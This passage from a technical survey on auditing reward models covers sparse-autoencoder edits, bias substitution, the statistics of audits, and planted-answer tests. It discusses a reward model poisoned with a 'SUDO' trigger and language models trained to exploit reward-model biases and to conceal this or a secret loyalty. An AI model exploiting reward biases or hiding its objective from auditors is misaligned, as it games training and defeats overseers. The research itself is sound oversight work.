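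### Suppressing sparse features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used sparse autoencoders to make a narrower edit. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. The team looked for autoencoder entries that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, and set the ten best to zero. The autoencoders came from the base language model and rebuilt the reward models' states well only in the first ten layers, so the team made the edit there.

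They tested six reward models on RM-Bench. The correct response has the better formatting in its easy comparisons, the incorrect response does in the hard ones, and the two are formatted the same way in the normal ones. Suppressing the entries raised average accuracy on the hard comparisons by 7.3 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 5.1, since formatting no longer helped as much. Accuracy on the normal comparisons fell by 1.0 point.

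The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states. For one of the models, from Skywork, the results were as follows:

| Skywork model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Ten sparse entries suppressed | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that removing the bias requires the sparse decomposition. In this model, however, the subtraction seems to have reversed the preference for formatting instead of only removing it. It takes the same amount away from every response, even a plain one. Fein and colleagues used an edit that takes away only what each response contains, and it caused no such collapse, although it concerned other biases and the last layer. The comparison shows that a crude subtraction fails, but it doesn't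 show that only sparse features can work.

The main comparison also lacks a control that suppresses ten other entries. This matters because the method replaces each hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which changes the scores even when no entry is suppressed.

Entries found in one reward model did not transfer safely to another. Applying the Skywork model's entries to Tulu, a reward model from AllenAI, raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 33.9 to 62.3 percent but lowered it on the normal ones from 73.8 to 63.4 percent. Both sides of a normal comparison have the same formatting, so the edit must have damaged something other than the model's handling of formatting.

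### Repairing unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests edits on comparisons that a reward model ranked correctly until the researchers altered them. In one type of alteration, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score until the ranking flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also used a reward model that had been poisoned so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed its preferences.

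The paper compares two repairs. The first suppresses the autoencoder entries that the alterations activate most. The second leaves the hidden state unchanged and learns a correction to the score from all the entries. The results below are for comparisons about harmlessness.

| Reward model and alteration | Repair | Original pairs still right | Altered pairs put right | RewardBench 2, before and after |
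|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | Suppression | 76.8% | 44.0% | 83.0% → 59.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | Correction | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% → 83.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B, added phrases | Suppression | 74.8% | 60.5% | 83.0% → 57.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B, added phrases | Correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 83.0% → 82.6% |
| Poisoned model, trigger word | Suppression | 95.6% | 95.1% | 41.8% → 41.3% |
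| Poisoned model, trigger word | Correction | 97.7% | 21.3% | 41.8% → 41.5% |

Suppression worked best when the cause was a single known word. In the Skywork model, it corrected fewer than two thirds of the altered pairs and lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score by more than 20 points, so the suppressed entries were evidently also useful for other things.

The correction had milder side effects, but its success is weaker evidence about causes. It can learn to subtract points from any response that contains a reassuring phrase, without changing whatever made the reward model favour that phrase. Detecting an alteration is even weaker evidence. A classifier correctly identified 94.9 percent of paraphrased and original pairs from the autoencoder's entries, compared with 56.1 percent from the raw hidden states. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and not the originals, so the classifier may have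 recognised GPT-4o's style rather than what flipped the ranking.

### What an intervention proves about a name

A successful intervention shows that an edit changes the score on the texts tested, but not that the edited feature is named correctly. GPT-4o-mini described one feature from the SteerRM study as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Its strongest examples, from property listings and a staff introduction, all contain the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. Suppressing the feature would have the same effect whether it was named for key attributes or for bold type. To decide between the two names, an analyst could put unimportant words in bold and describe key attributes in plain text, then see which activates the feature and changes the score.

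The length direction is ambiguous in the same way. The longer answers came from an instruction to explain more, give more detail at each step and add context, so the direction may represent explanation as much as length. Either could account for the improvement on mathematics problems.

Fein and colleagues tested more directly whether their uncertainty direction represents uncertainty. They had derived the direction from a single sentence pattern, so they looked at 257 comparisons in RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed the reward model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told which one the edited model preferred. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the others 2.40. The direction is therefore related to uncertainty beyond the original wording, but the small difference suggests that many of the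 changed choices had other causes.

### When the language model adapts

An edit that works on existing responses can fail once a language model starts to exploit the edited score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it replaced one bias with another. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left both unchanged.

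They also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of audit responses can rule this out. Their construction has four cases with the same reward model, edit and audit data, which differ only in the language model at the start of training. The edit improves the true reward in the first case, improves it while changing another bias in the second, makes things worse by shifting to another bias in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The audit scores are identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit set.

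## How should an audit of a reward model be run and tested?

Scores on a fixed set of responses can't show what a language model will learn from an edited reward, but an auditor can use them to test narrower claims, such as that a reward model scores apologies higher than people think they deserve. The procedure below starts with the tests that need the fewest resources, so that most mistaken claims fail early.

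| Step | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | No possible result would count against it |
| 2. List what the compared responses could reveal | The responses hardly ever differ on the feature |
| 3. Choose a basis and say why | An equally defensible basis removes or reverses the feature's contribution |
| 4. Refit with other seeds and other data | The feature has no match in the new fits |
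| 5. Run a null comparison | Random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained network do as well |
| 6. Control for known confounds | The effect vanishes between responses of equal length, format and origin |
| 7. Intervene | Changing only the feature leaves the score where it was |
| 8. Report what failed | The finding is no stronger than the best of that many chance results |

Auditors should specify which reward model a claim is about, because the same bias can have opposite signs in two models, as Fein and colleagues found for length. They should also specify the kind of prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that a leading Skywork reward model strongly preferred lists in answers to everyday how-to questions but not in answers to a broad mix of prompts. Finally, auditors should specify whether the claim is about the annotators,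 the score or a language model trained with the reward model. Testing a claim about annotators requires data on human choices, while testing one about the score requires only the reward model. Testing a claim about the language model requires training one, or at least using the reward model to select responses.

The second step applies to benchmarks as well as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that predict the labels in a dataset. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, every response that matched one pattern of apologetic refusal had the same label, so a reward model could get those pairs right just by looking for apologies. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. Those questions may have no surface cues, or they may have cues that the candidates could not express, and the same uncertainty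 remains after any audit that finds nothing.

Refitting can mean repeating the analysis, for instance with a new autoencoder, to see whether a feature depends on the method. It can also mean retraining the reward model to see whether a preference depends on the starting values or the base model. Outside auditors often lack the means to retrain, but they can compare the reward models that Christian and colleagues have published from their controlled training runs.

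The confounds in step 6 should include the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

For step 7, *RewardExplainer* (2026) sets a strict rule. It keeps a proposed bias only if edits in both directions confirm it and the reward model disagreed with people about the pair that suggested it. But the search starts from only 50 pairs per reward model. A bias that appears in 2 percent of pairs would be absent from 36 percent of samples of that size.

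### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose an autoencoder yields 32 candidate features, and an auditor wants to know which predict people's choices. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 32 features with no effect would produce 1.6 false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 81 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. To pass, a feature's win rate must be at least 3.16 standard errors from 50 percent.

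Now suppose that the response with more of some feature really wins 55 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this, the auditor needs

n = ((3.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 1,600

comparisons. The numbers 0.5 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of a single outcome at win rates of 50 and 55 percent, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80 percent power. The requirement falls quickly as the effect grows:

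| True win rate | Comparisons needed, one feature tested | Comparisons needed, 32 features tested |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 190 | 400 |

Only comparisons in which the responses differ on the feature count towards these totals. If the responses differ in 9 percent of pairs, as they did on compliance with violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF, the auditor needs nearly 18,000 pairs to get 1,600 useful comparisons. The totals also assume that the comparisons are independent. If each annotator judges 10 useful comparisons and outcomes from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many useful comparisons, or about 3,000 instead of 1,600. The auditor should choose and name the features on different data from those used to count the wins.

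Failing the test is weak evidence that people don't care about a feature. With 1,600 comparisons, a feature with a true win rate of 52 percent has only a 6 percent chance of passing. A reward model can score any number of rewritten pairs, but human judgments are scarce, so an audit can usually measure the model's preference much more precisely than the human preference it is supposed to match.

### An unstable axis in a stable plane

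Suppose the auditor has 1,600 useful comparisons for each of two perpendicular features. The first, which a language model named "apology", has a win rate of 55 percent. The second, "hedging", has a win rate of 50 percent. The auditor repeats the analysis with another seed and finds the same plane, with principal angles near zero, but the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. If responses vary equally in every direction in the plane, a small effect shrinks with the cosine of the angle, so each new feature has an expected win rate of 50 + 5 × 0.71, or 53.5 percent.

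| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates on the two axes | 55% and 50% | 53.5% and 53.5% |
| Standard errors from 50% | 4.0 and 0 | 2.8 and 2.8 |
| Axes that pass the threshold of 3.16 | One | None |
| Sum of the squared standard errors | 16 | 16 |

An auditor who had only the first fit would report that people like apologies, while one who had only the second would report no preference. The sum in the last row doesn't depend on the axes and has a probability of 0.0016 of exceeding 12.9 by chance, so both fits support the claim that something in this plane affects people's choices.

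For a more specific claim, the auditor can look for the direction in the plane that best predicts the choices, which doesn't depend on the axes either. In this example, that direction would lie close to the original apology axis, but its standard error would be about 14 degrees, so the auditor would need to test the name on new responses. If the second fit had also failed to recover the plane, the auditor would have to drop the whole claim.

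### An early audit by regression

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, audited two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model had learned from three other datasets, and the later one had also learned from the 160,800 comparisons of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible side effects. The team then fitted

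score = αᵢ + Σ βₖtₖ + error

where tₖ is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 if not, and αᵢ is a constant for each pair that absorbs the effect of the prompt.

The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2, so 2.09 points is a large effect. Comparing the two models is a useful control because HH-RLHF can't be the source of anything the earlier model already rewarded.

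The later model ranked 26 percent of the pairs against the human choice, including 8 percent that the earlier model had ranked correctly. Some of these disagreements may be annotator errors. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice on 86 percent of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34 percent of those that both got wrong. In 73 percent of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither response. Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are partly responsible for the disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share a bias that the annotators lack.

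As an intervention, the team had another language model change the style of 1 percent of the pairs. The share that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74 to 71 percent. Only changes in sentiment had a significant effect, multiplying the odds of a new error by about 1.1. The team used a single rewrite, so changes it didn't request could have contributed.

SEAL would have trouble at the third and fourth steps. Its coefficients depend on which 19 features the team chose, and some labels changed when other language models assigned them.

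### Audits in 2026

Wang and colleagues searched for biases without starting from a fixed list of them. They audited Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. For each of 20 topics, a language model read sampled responses with their scores and proposed features that might raise the score. Another language model rewrote responses with and without each feature. The search favoured features that raised the reward model's score but made responses worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it generated variations on those features.

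This left 17 candidates from 7 of the topics. The researchers tested them on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies in case one had a quirk. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. In line with step 8, the researchers also reported that their first experiments with sparse autoencoders had been less fruitful.

One of the stranger findings was that the reward model often gives higher scores to text with extra spaces between words. This was discovered by chance, when a typo in a sampled response led the language model to suggest that typos raise the score. Typos actually lowered it by 0.40 points, and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91.

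A more worrying bias favored invented details in answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6 percent of the time. The main tests used no human raters, so the evidence that a feature is undesirable comes mostly from Claude. This is a minor problem for invented facts but a bigger one for questions of taste, such as whether TikTok ideas should come in long or short bullet points.

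OpenAI's audit of the goblin habit controlled for the task by comparing responses to the same problem, but it could only find words that someone had already noticed. A later search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The audit came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI removed the reward. Employees noticed the same habit when they tested the model.

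### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers need a case where they already know the answer to test whether an audit works. Simulated users served this purpose for recommenders. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a language model. They trained it on documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

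*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model. The model first read documents describing all the biases, then practised exploiting all but five of them. It learned to exploit those five too, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, although it had read about the five in the documents.

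Some audit methods worked less well on the new model. In the original study, having the model write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 percent. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. A sparse autoencoder did better, with one entry that was active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But the same entry also responded to chemistry and technology in ordinary text, and the researchers did not test whether a team of auditors would have recognised its meaning. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks at how fine-tuning changes a model's next-token predictions, recovered individual biases from the set of 52 as well as their common theme, AI. The biases it found depended on the texts used for the comparison.

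One model is a small sample, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent when it also had a tool that generated many varied texts for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent. Tools that produced good evidence on their own did not always help the agent, which sometimes neglected them or failed to draw the right conclusion.

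The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct, so false alarms did not lower its score. False alarms are common in practice. In the audits in *Distill to Detect* (2026), the models had been given a liking for owls or the soft drink Fanta, but about a quarter of the sessions reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. An auditor who ran ten independent sessions and believed any bias reported at least once would have about a 94 percent chance of accepting this false one. The researchers instead counted how often separate sessions recovered the same preference. A false alarm that recurs in a quarter of sessions could still look convincing, so auditors should also examine a model with no planted bias.

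### What the planted tests miss

In Anthropic's tests, the auditors examined a trained language model, and the biased reward models existed only in the documents. The tests therefore measure whether auditors can discover a language model's objective from its behaviour, internal activity or training data, but not whether they can find an unknown preference in a reward direction or avoid naming one that isn't there. The biases were also easy to put into words because they came from written descriptions. In AuditBench, models trained on documents about their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

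Wang and colleagues came closer by planting biases in a reward itself. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any response that contained headings, contained lists or opened with a word like "Sure", along with random noise to imitate everything else that affects scores. The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many did not, as we would expect from step 2. The success rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials, and the experiment tested only how well the model proposes candidates, not the rest of the audit.

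In a fuller test, researchers would train several reward models on comparisons with a known preference planted in them, and several more on comparisons without it. Auditors would examine all the models without knowing which were which. The results would show how many planted preferences the auditors missed and how many they reported that were not there.

### From accuracy to behaviour

Even a correct account of a reward model may not predict the behaviour that the reward model produces. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied personalised reward models used for reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds the reward to the language model's probabilities as each token is chosen. It compared a reward model's ordinary accuracy with its policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score ranks the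 preferred response first.

On a dataset of summaries, the rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. A τ of 0.31 means that 66 percent of pairs of methods are in the same order on both measures, compared with 50 percent by chance. Only eight methods had scores on both measures, and τ has a standard deviation of 0.29 for eight unrelated pairs of numbers, so the result is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

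Rezk and colleagues also used the methods to write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared the results with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost identical quality, and τ between accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.15). One method's reward model scored its own guided titles above unguided ones in almost every case, although the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the researchers' titles. These reward models had at most half a billion parameters, and guiding a model token by token differs from training it, so the figures may not apply to large reward models in ordinary training.

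*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in reinforcement learning. It trained the same language model with each of two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9 and 88.5 percent on RewardBench 2, for example). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks improved in one and collapsed in the other.

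Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct choices made for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 36.7 percent of the worse reward model's correct choices had unsound reasoning, compared with 20.1 percent for the better one. But two reward models can differ in many other ways that could also explain the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasoning and judged whether each model's reasoning matched it, so the measure partly reflects how much a model reasons like Gemini.

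Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy can mislead. In a simplified model of training, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the response's current probability. A mediocre response with a probability of 0.3 and a reward 0.2 above average gets a push of 0.06. An excellent one with a probability of 0.01 and a reward 0.9 above average gets only 0.009, so training can stall on the mediocre response. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward would then speed up learning, while an error on a response that the language model almost never writes would hardly matter. Ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. Measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the results of training better, but the correlation was still weak in some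 cases. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own accuracy scores track the quality of the resulting responses more closely than those of other benchmarks do.

An audit of a correction should include responses selected using the reward model or generated by a model trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such responses are enough to distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, provided the auditor can measure true quality and tracks the other unwanted features. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all the necessary evidence.

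One version that takes little compute is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one. When Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction this way, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

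Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with at least two language models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A correction that passes these tests may still have shifted the problem to an unmeasured feature.
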